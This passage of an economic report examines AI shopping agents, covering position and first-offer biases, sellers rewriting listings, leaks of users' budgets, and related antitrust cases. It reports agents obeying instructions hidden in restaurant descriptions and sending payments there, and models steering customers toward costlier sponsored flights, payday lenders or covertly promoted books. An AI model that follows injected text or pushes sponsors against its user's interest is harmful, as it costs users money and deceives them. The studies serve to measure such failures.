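| Top row, fourth | 15 | 12 | 17 |
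| Bottom row, first | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Bottom row, second | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Bottom row, third | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5 | 4 | 12 |

Advertising would therefore still work on these agents, because it buys a better position on the page. GPT-4.1 would give about 32 of 100 orders to a product with a "Sponsored" label in the top left corner, compared with 4 to an unlabelled one in the bottom right.

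Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with one right answer. The three models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, but they were less reliable without instructions. When eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Users will get better results if they state what matters to them instead of asking for "a good stapler".

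### What a place in the list is worth

Suppose a seller earns $20 on each grinder. Moving its listing from the bottom right to the top left of the page brings 33 more orders for every 100 agents that run on GPT-4.1, worth up to $660. The same move brings 7 more orders, worth $140, if the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4, and only one more, worth $20, if they run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform that sells places to merchants therefore needs to know which model the agents run on, which is easier to work out when they identify themselves to the shop.

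Whoever orders the list of products an agent sees can sell positions in it. An agent that browses a shop's own pages, as Muse does, sees products in the order the shop chose. If merchants instead send their products to the agent's operator as a feed, the operator can arrange them before the model sees them.

The operator could also remove the bias by showing the model the same products in several orders and buying the one it picks most often. That multiplies the computation needed for each choice and leaves the operator with no favored position to sell. Telling the model to ignore position did little to reduce the bias in the mock shop, and the bias remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list.

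Their figures come from the October 2025 version of the study. Developers have since released newer models, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit that measures each marketing cue by the price rise it can offset, found that agents still strongly favoured the first option. Wadi and Ma (2026), however, in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found position effects mainly when models were set to reason briefly. With more reasoning, every model that had neglected products in the middle of the list neglected them less. They suggest that what a listing displays may now matter more than its position. Longer reasoning costs more, so free agents run on tight budgets may be the easiest to sway.

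Differences between models can also move sales from one merchant to another. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If every shopper moved from Claude to GPT-4.1, Fitbit would lose over 40% of its sales of that watch without changing anything. Some staplers were never chosen. Updating a model can also shift sales. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and many products' shares changed.

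Sellers can also adapt their listings to AI shoppers. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features, and compared 200 purchases before and after. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Only one seller at a time rewrote its listing, and much of the gain would probably cancel out if all eight did.

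### The first offer

A shop's agent can also make offers to the buyer's agent, as Meta plans with its Personal Agent Protocol. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's agent searched, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one. An order that lacked anything the customer had asked for was worth nothing. The researchers ran each test five times with models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated the experiment with building contractors in place of restaurants.

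When agents received three offers one after another, they took the first 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The agent that compared offers the most, GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor, still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

The three businesses appear to have been identical, so an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. A result from the same market suggests this habit does harm when offers differ. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues think the longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, some of which replied first. They had set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible, so its result may overstate the problem.

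A business's position in the search results, by contrast, made little difference to the strongest models. Position did matter in the mock shop, where the agent had to decide from the page alone. Here it could write to several businesses and ask for details, so the list was only a starting point.

If Muse behaved like these agents, a merchant that answered quickly would beat a slower one with a better price, and Meta could charge merchants to have their messages delivered first. An operator could prevent this by holding all the offers until the last one arrived. The finding comes from tests of 2025 models, and a newer agent might wait for all the offers without being told to.

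The models differed more in how well they resisted outright trickery. Some restaurants in the simulation claimed fake awards, spread rumours about competitors or hid instructions to the agent in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the restaurant with the hidden instructions.

### When platforms and sellers exploit the same bias

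A platform can learn that selling high positions in its ranking brings in money, and sellers can learn that certain phrases win orders, without either knowing why. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market where both learn by trial and error. Six sellers differ in quality. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and on what sellers pay, and which products get badges. Sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. Affonso averaged the results of 100 runs of 20,000 rounds each, measuring success as the quality of the product bought minus its price.

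- When only the sellers adapted, buyers did 9.6% better than in a market where nobody did.
- When only the platform adapted, they did 27.0% worse.
- When both adapted, they did 37.1% worse.

Together, the platform and sellers caused more than twice the 17.4% loss that adding their separate effects would predict. A seller's persuasive description works best where the agent notices it, and the platform sells those places.

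When the platform ranked products by quality, buyers benefited from sellers rewriting their descriptions to attract the agent. Better sellers earned more on each sale, so they could put more effort into their descriptions, which drew the agent's attention to better products. Rewriting still helped buyers when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking, but hurt them badly when payments counted for everything. Affonso reports no results between those two levels, so rewriting could start to hurt buyers anywhere between them. An operator might therefore be able to sell some influence over its shortlist with little harm, as long as quality still counts.

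The buyer in this market is simulated by a formula rather than a live model. Affonso took the strength of its biases from studies such as the one by Allouah and colleagues, and made position count for eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price, which looks too strong. In the mock shop, an extra tenth of a star added 0.8 points to a product's score with GPT-4.1, compared with 1.0 for being in the top row. With Gemini, the extra tenth of a star added more than the top row did. The buyers in the simulation also never leave, however badly the agent shops for them. The 37% is therefore more useful as a warning about how the two strategies combine than as an estimate of the loss.

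The usual test in antitrust law is whether there was an agreement or other coordination. Here the platform and the sellers never communicate, and each would gain from its own actions regardless of what the other did.

### What an agent reveals about its user

An AI agent needs to know something about its customer to shop well, and a seller can learn about the customer from how the agent behaves. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI buyer discuss wireless headphones with an AI seller for up to four rounds. Some buyers received a description of the customer, such as a frugal graduate student or a serious audiophile, but no budget. Others received only a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. A third AI then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay. The experiment included 720 conversations, and the customers' limits ranged from $50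 to $500.

For described customers, the guess of what they would pay rose by $100 for every extra $100 they would actually pay. For customers with a secret budget, it rose by only $21. Deleting the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation only reduced the $100 rise to $93, because the agent's questions still revealed what its customer would pay. For example, an agent acting for a student asked whether better noise cancelling was worth another $40, while one acting for an audiophile did not.

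This information is worth money to merchants. Suppose the headphones cost a shop $40 to supply, and one customer would pay $100 and another $150. If the shop has to charge both the same price, it does best at $100 and makes a profit of $120. If it can tell them apart, it can charge the second customer $150 and make $170. Merchants might accept a higher commission from an operator whose agents let them do this, although the user would pay the extra $50.

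The experiment shows only that the information leaks, since the seller never used it to set a price. The researchers also wrote the customer descriptions and chose the limits attached to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the guesser, so part of the accuracy may come from the model applying the same stereotypes about students and audiophiles in each role. The limits of real customers who don't fit the stereotypes, such as students with rich parents, would be harder to guess. Users can partly protect themselves by giving the agent a spending limit and saying little about who they are, but they would get less suitable recommendations.

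### Sellers who respond to the assistants

Agents could also help people avoid charges they would otherwise overlook, and merchants would then try to recover the lost income. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* simulates this in 30 car rental markets, each with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. The sellers advertise a daily rate below their cost and make up the difference with two fees. One is for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter can prevent. The other is for an optional extra that the contract includes unless someone cancels it online, which an assistant can do.

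Half the renters then received an assistant. Those renters spent $13.70 a day less if the sellers could not respond. When the sellers did respond, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and lowered the fees, which reduced the renters' saving to $8.70 a day. An operator could charge users for such an assistant, but about a third of its value to them would disappear as merchants adjust.

About $5 of the $8.70 came from a lower bill, and the rest came from getting a car at all. One in six renters without an assistant ended the day with no car and paid $120 for taxis. The operator might therefore do better to promise that errands get done than savings on fees.

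People without an assistant could have paid for everyone else's savings, because the higher daily rate applied to them too. A simpler model without language models predicted that they would pay $3.60 a day more. In the simulated markets, their spending rose by only $0.38, too little to distinguish from no change, because sellers also dropped many of the fees these people used to pay. The result depended heavily on how sellers behaved. People without an assistant paid $5.60 a day more when sellers fought to keep large fees, and $4.70 less when sellers followed a pricing tool that dropped the fees.

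Merchants can also respond by making it harder to cancel. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with an assistant cancelled in time on 13% of rentals, compared with 97% when the assistant could cancel online.

The simulated renters read the contract on 82.5% of days, whereas studies of real shoppers find that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 open such terms. The researchers had planned to treat that much reading as a sign that the model was unsuitable, but they went ahead under a fallback rule they had set beforehand. Real renters know less about the fees, so an assistant might save them more than it saved the simulated renters, and sellers could lose more.

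### Agents that favour a sponsor

In all these experiments the agent tried to do its best for the buyer, but an operator can also tell an agent to promote a particular seller. Wu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they were booking assistants for a travel site sponsored by some airlines, then had them advise a customer who wanted to fly to Mumbai. One flight cost $500 to $700, and a sponsor's flight with a similar schedule cost $1,200 to $1,500. Most of the models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time.

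In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten models that anyone can download and run, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using 100 trials per model. The ten downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The lowest rate was 17%. The two highest, 81% and 73%, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026, so newer models are not necessarily harder to steer.

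Few sensible operators would want this result. At a 4% commission on flights costing $1,350 and $600, the sponsor's flight earns the operator $30 more and costs the customer $750 more. An operator that valued each dollar of the customer's money at even five cents of its own would refuse. The models followed a mild instruction without weighing what it cost the customer, so an operator that sells sponsorship has to set limits itself. In another test, the customer was short of money and the sponsors were payday lenders. The OpenAI models recommended one in all 200 trials, and the other models did in 958 of 1,000.

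Users can defend themselves by first asking for a neutral table comparing the options. When the customer did this, the ten models recommended the sponsor's flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. But users have to know to ask for the table, and those who let the agent buy unsupervised never see a recommendation they could question.

The exact rates depend on how researchers count. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues found 4.7% where they expected about 65%, because the AI grading the answers ran out of room before giving a verdict. They also found a rate of 45% for GPT-4o, well below the roughly 71% that the original results imply, and suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

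### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the same thing on people. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, a random fifth of which were secretly "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The last column shows how accurately participants identified the sponsored books, counting those who noticed nothing as zero.

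| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

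Moving the sponsored books to the top did little to raise the share of people who chose one above the 20% expected from random choice. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate, and the five models were about equally persuasive. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others and hedged their praise of its competitors. The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Position strongly affects an agent that chooses alone, but it may be worth little to sponsors when a person makes the final choice. An operator would then have to sell sponsors influence over what its agent says.

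Disclosure worked poorly here. In economic models of advice, customers adjust for the commissions they know about, but the 400 participants who received the warning and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book more than half the time. Many could not say afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted.

The stakes were small, though. Participants got the book for free, and when Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead, only 30% to 39% kept it, however they had shopped. Most of them had little reason to resist a suggestion, while someone spending $200 on a grinder might look more closely. But the sponsors were also random. A real sponsor would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book, which should make persuasion easier.

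Suppose sponsors pay an operator $2 for each sale, and 100 users shop once a month. A chatbot that persuades them would bring in about $930 more a year than a search page. If each user is otherwise worth $60 a year, persuasion loses the operator money once 16 of the 100 leave. In the experiment, 22 of every 100 people who used the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed some bias. Each person shopped only once, so it is unknown how many of those 22 would have stopped using it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking the $1 fell by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had persuaded, and by one point among those who had used the search page. People may hold hidden advertising against a chatbot more than against a page of results.

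### What a mock shop leaves out

A model loses nothing when it buys the wrong product, so its choices are weak evidence of how people with limited money would react to an agent's mistakes. Those reactions are even harder to predict when models also play the customers. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, simulated consumers' answers varied less than people's and changed with the wording of the instructions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) adds that a model's choice of product does not measure how much a person benefits from it.

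Anthropic's *Project Deal* is closer to a real market. Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and agents set up from those interviews then bargained for them over real goods. Volunteers in such a test bear the consequences of the result, but they know they are in an experiment and have no history with the agent.

*Magentic Marketplace* also leaves out the effects of time, so its customers never learn from a bad meal and its merchants can't build a reputation. In a real market, a restaurant that won orders by replying first but cooked badly would get poor reviews, and agents give ratings a lot of weight. Repeated use could also help the operator if people stop checking an agent that has served them well for months.

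An operator could measure how merchants' payments affect users with the same kind of randomised test that would show whether agent orders are extra. It would let payments influence the shortlist for some users and not for others, then compare returns, complaints, spending and departures over a year. Outsiders can send the same request to an agent many times and see which products it picks, but they can't see which merchants paid or which users left.

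## Court and regulatory findings on defaults, commissions and access for agents

Companies rarely publish what they pay each other to reach customers, but a court can make them hand over contracts and internal messages and make their executives testify under oath. Court proceedings revealed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to remain the default search engine in Apple's browser.

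These records have limits as evidence about AI agents. A judge decides whether a company broke a particular law in a particular market, not whether a similar business would be profitable elsewhere. The record for the first Google trial closed in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. It may also have gaps, because the judge found that Google had destroyed employees' messages for years, even after being told to keep them. A higher court can also overturn a ruling, as one did with the order Amazon won against Perplexity.

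### Google's payments for default placement

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) presents one side's argument, but it takes the figures cited here from Mehta's findings.

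| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Google's payments for default placement in 2021 | $26.3 billion |
| US searches made through defaults covered by these deals | About 50% |
| US searches made in copies of Chrome that users downloaded themselves | About 20% |
| Google's share of US searches | 80% in 2009, nearly 90% in 2020 |
| Share of Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine | 6% |

Google paid its partners a share of the advertising income from searches made through the default, and these payments came to almost four times everything else it spent on search. It began sharing this income with Apple in 2005, when it feared that Yahoo might replace it, and in return became the only default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked for the option of choosing another default while keeping its share, but Google refused.

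Google also used its app store as leverage over Android phone makers. They need Google Play to sell their phones, and Google licensed it for free if they installed Chrome and put Google's search box on the home screen. Phone makers seldom install two apps that do the same job, so this usually kept rivals off the phone.

Every search also gave Google data to improve its results. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, an amount that would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised enough money, built its own index and could answer 60% of searches by itself, but it closed within four years, partly because it couldn't get efficient distribution.

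A startup with a good shopping agent could fail for the same reason if people ask whichever assistant came with their phone. But defaults don't explain all of Google's lead. Google argues on appeal that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it served their users best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Most people who tried Bing in the experiment went back to Google. Mehta also found that the contracts were not the only reason Google kept its monopoly.

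The payments also show who might keep the profit from an agent. Suppose a phone maker sells the default position for a shopping agent to one of two operators. Operator A would earn $96 a year from each user, and operator B would earn $60. A has to pay a little over $60 per user to outbid B, so it keeps less than $36. If B could also earn $96, the phone maker would get nearly all of the $96. Meta can put Muse in WhatsApp without paying for placement, which is a large part of the advantage of having an existing audience.

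### How the Google remedies treat AI products

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. The government wanted Google to sell Chrome and to stop paying for search placement, and he refused both. He did ban exclusive deals, and he extended the ban to generative AI products, such as Google's Gemini assistant, so that Google could not repeat with AI what it had done with search. Google itself had proposed including them. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which covers devices sold in the United States, Google:

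- may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get Google Play
- may not pay phone makers or mobile networks to keep rival AI products off their devices
- may pay Apple to make Gemini the default in one feature, such as Siri, but not on condition that Google is also the default in another, such as Safari
- may not sign a default deal that lasts more than a year

These rules affect the last condition for profit, that rivals do not undercut the fee. A rival company can bid for each default every year, and a phone maker can install its agent alongside Gemini without losing Google's payments. But the rules apply only to Google. Meta or OpenAI could still sign an exclusive deal with a phone maker, subject to ordinary antitrust law, which is hard to use against a firm with a small market share.

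The judgment also gives competitors some of what Google gained from its scale. Companies that plan to compete with Google in search, including AI companies, can apply for a one-time copy of some of Google's index data and for some data on what users searched for and clicked. They can also buy Google's search results for five years, covering at most 40% of their searches in the first year and a falling share after that.

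Google's duty to supply search results may be of limited use to a shopping agent, because it covers only searches by human users and the judgment excludes "synthetic queries". A person who asks an agent for a coffee grinder makes one request, but the agent might turn it into 20 searches of its own. If those count as synthetic, Google does not have to answer them.

Google has appealed against the ruling, arguing that Mehta defined the search market too narrowly, that its browser deals were lawful competition and that he should not have ordered it to share data. It doesn't dispute that its Android deals were exclusive. The government and the states filed their own appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Their appeal concerns only the payments, and they no longer ask for the sale of Chrome. When the government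 filed its brief on 21 October 2026, the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

The dispute over payments matters most for agents. Mehta accepted that phone makers would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay the most. He allowed the payments anyway, because a ban might hurt phone makers and browser companies, and because AI companies had more money to compete with than earlier search rivals did. The government argues that he should have made sure competition would recover before weighing the harm to Google's partners. If the government wins, Google could lose the ability to outbid other firms for search defaults. The companies that sell those defaults would then need other income, and an AI company with a large budget would be an obvious buyer.

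### Apple's fee on purchases made outside its store

If Muse sent buyers to a shop's own checkout, Meta would have to charge for a sale it did not process. Apple has fought over such a fee since 2020, when it removed Fortnite from the App Store and the game's maker, Epic Games, sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's federal antitrust claims. But she found Apple had broken California law by preventing developers from pointing users to other ways of paying, and in 2021 she ordered it to stop.

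Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a click, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. Its usual commission had been 15% to 30%, according to TechSpot's *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*. On a $10 purchase inside the app, a developer who paid the full rate gave Apple $3. If the buyer used a link instead, the developer would owe Apple $2.70 and, at Shopify's usual card rate, $0.59 to a payment processor. The total would be $3.29, which is $0.29 more than the fee for the in-app purchase.

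In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court and banned it from charging any commission on linked purchases. In December the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but told her to reconsider the ban. Bloomberg's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) quotes the judges saying that Apple "is entitled to some compensation" for intellectual property used directly to make those purchases possible.

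Nobody had set the amount of Apple's app commission by August 2026. 9to5Mac reported that the Supreme Court declined to pause the process of setting it. *Apple loses bid to stay app commission process* (Swift and May, 2026) reported in August that Gonzalez Rogers also refused to pause it, accusing Apple of "delay, delay, delay". The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding, so the commission could change again or the question could become moot.

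The case only indirectly affects the condition that merchants agree to pay. Epic's victory rests on an order that applies to Apple, and a merchant that signs a contract with Meta is in a different position from a developer with no other way onto an iPhone. But the appeals court's approach to the fee carries over, because it considered what the seller had used rather than what share of the sale the intermediary could collect. If an operator spent $1 on computing to sell a $200 grinder and charged $8, a merchant could use the court's reasoning to argue for a fee closer to $1. The operator could reply that finding the buyer is worth far more than the computing.

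### Amazon's treatment of sellers who charge less elsewhere

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023 along with 17 states. The FTC alleges that many sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue in total, and that Amazon can charge this much because it makes products harder to find if their sellers offer lower prices on other sites. It also alleges that sellers have to use Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, and that they lose many buyers if they don't qualify. Amazon replies that it shows customers low prices because they want them and that sellers are free to deliver orders themselves.

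These are allegations. Judge John Chun allowed the main claims to proceed in 2024, and by late 2025 he had set the trial for February 2027. A trial could produce figures on how much sellers lost when Amazon demoted them. Outside researchers have had to estimate those losses from rankings.

The punishment for charging less elsewhere matters more for AI agents than the fee does. If Amazon hides products that cost less elsewhere, merchants will probably charge the same price everywhere, and an agent that compares shops will find no savings. A ruling against Amazon would therefore give users a better reason to let agents shop for them, which is the first condition for profit.

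A ruling in the FTC's case against Amazon could also restrict operators later. An agent that stopped buying from shops because they charge less to customers who buy directly would be doing what the FTC accuses Amazon of. The same legal theory couldn't apply to Muse now because the FTC has to prove that Amazon has monopoly power, and Muse is much too small to have it.

### Google Shopping and the Digital Markets Act

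In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price comparison service in its search results. Google put that service at the top, with pictures, while its ranking rules pushed rival sites down. The highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four. After Google demoted them, some rivals lost 85% of their traffic from Google in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany.

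The EU's highest court upheld the fine against Google in September 2024. It also said that a dominant company does not break the law every time it favours its own product. The court ruled against Google because its traffic was vital to the comparison sites, they had no good substitute for it, and Google ranked them by rules it didn't apply to its own service. An agent that most people used for shopping could end up in the same position as Google. But the case would be a poor precedent if Meta ranked merchants by what they paid, because Meta would be steering users without favouring its own product.

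The Commission took more than seven years to reach the 2017 decision, and the appeals took another seven. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to work faster by setting duties in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission names. Several of these duties could apply to an AI assistant.

| What a gatekeeper has to do | Condition for profit it affects |
|---|---|
| Rank its own products by the same fair terms as those of rivals | Merchants need not buy a place that the platform gives its own products for free |
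| Let merchants charge less elsewhere | A rival agent with a lower fee can offer users lower prices |
| Let merchants promote offers to customers they met on the platform | Merchants can win customers away from the agent and avoid the fee |
| Let users change default settings easily | Rivals can win users from the default agent |

These duties apply only to the services the Commission lists for each gatekeeper. Virtual assistants are one of the categories in the law, but the Commission listed none when it named the first gatekeepers in 2023. A service normally qualifies once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Muse has no users there, since Meta offers it only in the United States and Canada. If Meta launched Muse in Europe, the law's limits on combining users' data across a gatekeeper's services could apply from the start, because WhatsApp is already a listed service.

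The ban on equal-price clauses would cost operators the most. French hotels that gained the freedom to charge different prices mostly kept their online prices unchanged because they feared losing their ranking, so a ban without a check on retaliation may change little. The Digital Markets Act also forbids gatekeepers from achieving the same result as these clauses by other means, but to enforce this, a regulator would have to notice that an agent had stopped recommending a shop.

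### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent. When someone asks the agent to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's shop, and it repeated this after the launch. Much of the dispute concerned how Comet identified itself. Browsers normally send each website a short text identifying the type of software, and Perplexity chose not to have Comet disclose when its agent was at work. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the agent.

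| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues and asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants it |
| 17 March 2026 | The injunction is due to take effect, but the Ninth Circuit has paused it |
| 4 August 2026 | Three Ninth Circuit judges lift the injunction |
| 18 August 2026 | Amazon asks for a new hearing before 11 judges |
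| 10 September 2026 | The court refuses |

In its case against Perplexity, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian law. Judge Chesney called the case close at the hearing, but in her order she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told the company to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported a pause that kept the order from taking effect.

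In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Smith, 2026), the appeals court considered who had entered Amazon's computers, not whether Amazon had given permission.

The court decided that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help, and that Perplexity does not. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a protected computer, which means a person or a company. The agent is neither, so the court treated it as a tool. The Supreme Court held in an earlier case that accessing a computer means entering it. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The user's browser requests the page from Amazon, and the agent reads what the browser displays. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court decided that this is not enough to count as entering.

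The court added that judges must read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's interpretation, people who asked Comet to buy something might have been helping to commit a federal crime, and the court doubted that Congress intended this.

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that had users' permission to send messages through their accounts but kept going after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed, without examining the question, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court left the earlier decision standing and warns that Perplexity may still face other legal trouble.

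The court was also unconvinced that Amazon had suffered much harm. Amazon had argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option and leave customers unhappy with Amazon. The judges doubted that people would blame Amazon for the mistakes of an agent they had chosen. Perplexity told the court that Amazon had sued because it wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

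### Amazon's objections and what remains open

Amazon argued in its request for a new hearing that the judges had ignored the facts Chesney found and refused to follow the Facebook case (MLex, 2026). It gave the example of a user who might tell Comet to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software would then choose Amazon, log in with the user's saved details and click through to the order. Amazon said that because the user never decided to visit Amazon, Perplexity made "all the decisions and took all the actions" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*).

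MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused Amazon's request, but the paper towels are a serious problem for the argument that the user does the accessing. The court left room for a different answer if an operator has more control over its agent. An operator that chooses the shop, partly for a higher commission, has more control than one that follows the user's instructions. The discretion that lets an operator earn money by steering purchases could therefore weaken its legal protection.

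The decision also depends on the fact that Comet runs on the user's machine, so Perplexity's servers do not contact the shop directly. Some other agents browse from a computer in the operator's data centre, which does contact the shop directly, so their operators would lack the main fact on which Perplexity won. An agent that works inside a messaging app while the phone is in the user's pocket probably has to run from a data centre.

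Smith listed other questions that the court did not answer. Amazon might still sue on other grounds, such as state-law claims for damage or interference. It can also set terms of service that forbid its customers to use agents, as Rijo (2026) also notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. But enforcing those terms would punish Amazon's own customers. If a customer spends $1,000 a year at Amazon, $100 of it through an agent, closing the account to stop the agent also loses Amazon the other $900.

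The case has gone back to Chesney, who still has to decide it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in the western states, and it concerns only a preliminary injunction. A court elsewhere could reach a different conclusion, particularly about an agent that runs in a data centre. Airlines and retailers have a stake in the answer, and their trade associations filed briefs in the appeal.

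The ruling does not require shops to let agents in. Amazon may still try to detect and block them, and a shop that wants to keep out Muse can do the same. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the ruling as a potential "measure of protection" for AI developers. The ruling is relevant to whether merchants agree to pay, because a merchant that can't rely on hacking law to keep agents out has less to gain by refusing a deal. But the ruling does not entitle an operator to a commission, which still requires a contract.

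### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

Meta has argued for access to other companies' shops while restricting access to its own messaging service. Businesses can pay to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp, and OpenAI, Microsoft and several startups used this service to offer AI assistants inside the app. In October 2025 Meta changed the service's terms to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant, effective 15 January 2026. Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app.

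Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms excluding rival chatbots during the investigation, because it thought the exclusion could do lasting harm to competition in the meantime. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose a similar temporary order. Meta said that the chatbots strained a system built for other purposes and that people could find AI assistants in app stores and on the web. In March it offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid for each message.

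Temporary orders of this kind keep a market open during an investigation and do not establish that a company broke the law. They also show how far a regulator thinks a company can use one product's audience to gain users for another. The evidence on that is mixed, since hardly anyone in Zou's American survey relied on Meta AI although it was already in WhatsApp. Muse has given people a better reason to use an assistant there, so excluding rivals would be worth more to Meta now than in 2025.

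These cases affect whether rivals can undercut Meta's fee. Suppose a rival shopping agent pays WhatsApp $0.05 per message and sends 20 messages per conversation, for a total of $1. If one conversation in ten leads to a $200 purchase, the rival pays WhatsApp $10 per purchase, more than the $8 it would earn from a 4% commission. Muse would not have this cost. A rival could therefore have full access to WhatsApp and still be unable to compete there, so regulators have to look at the price of access as well as the ban.

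### Rules on disclosure and on the agent's duty to its user

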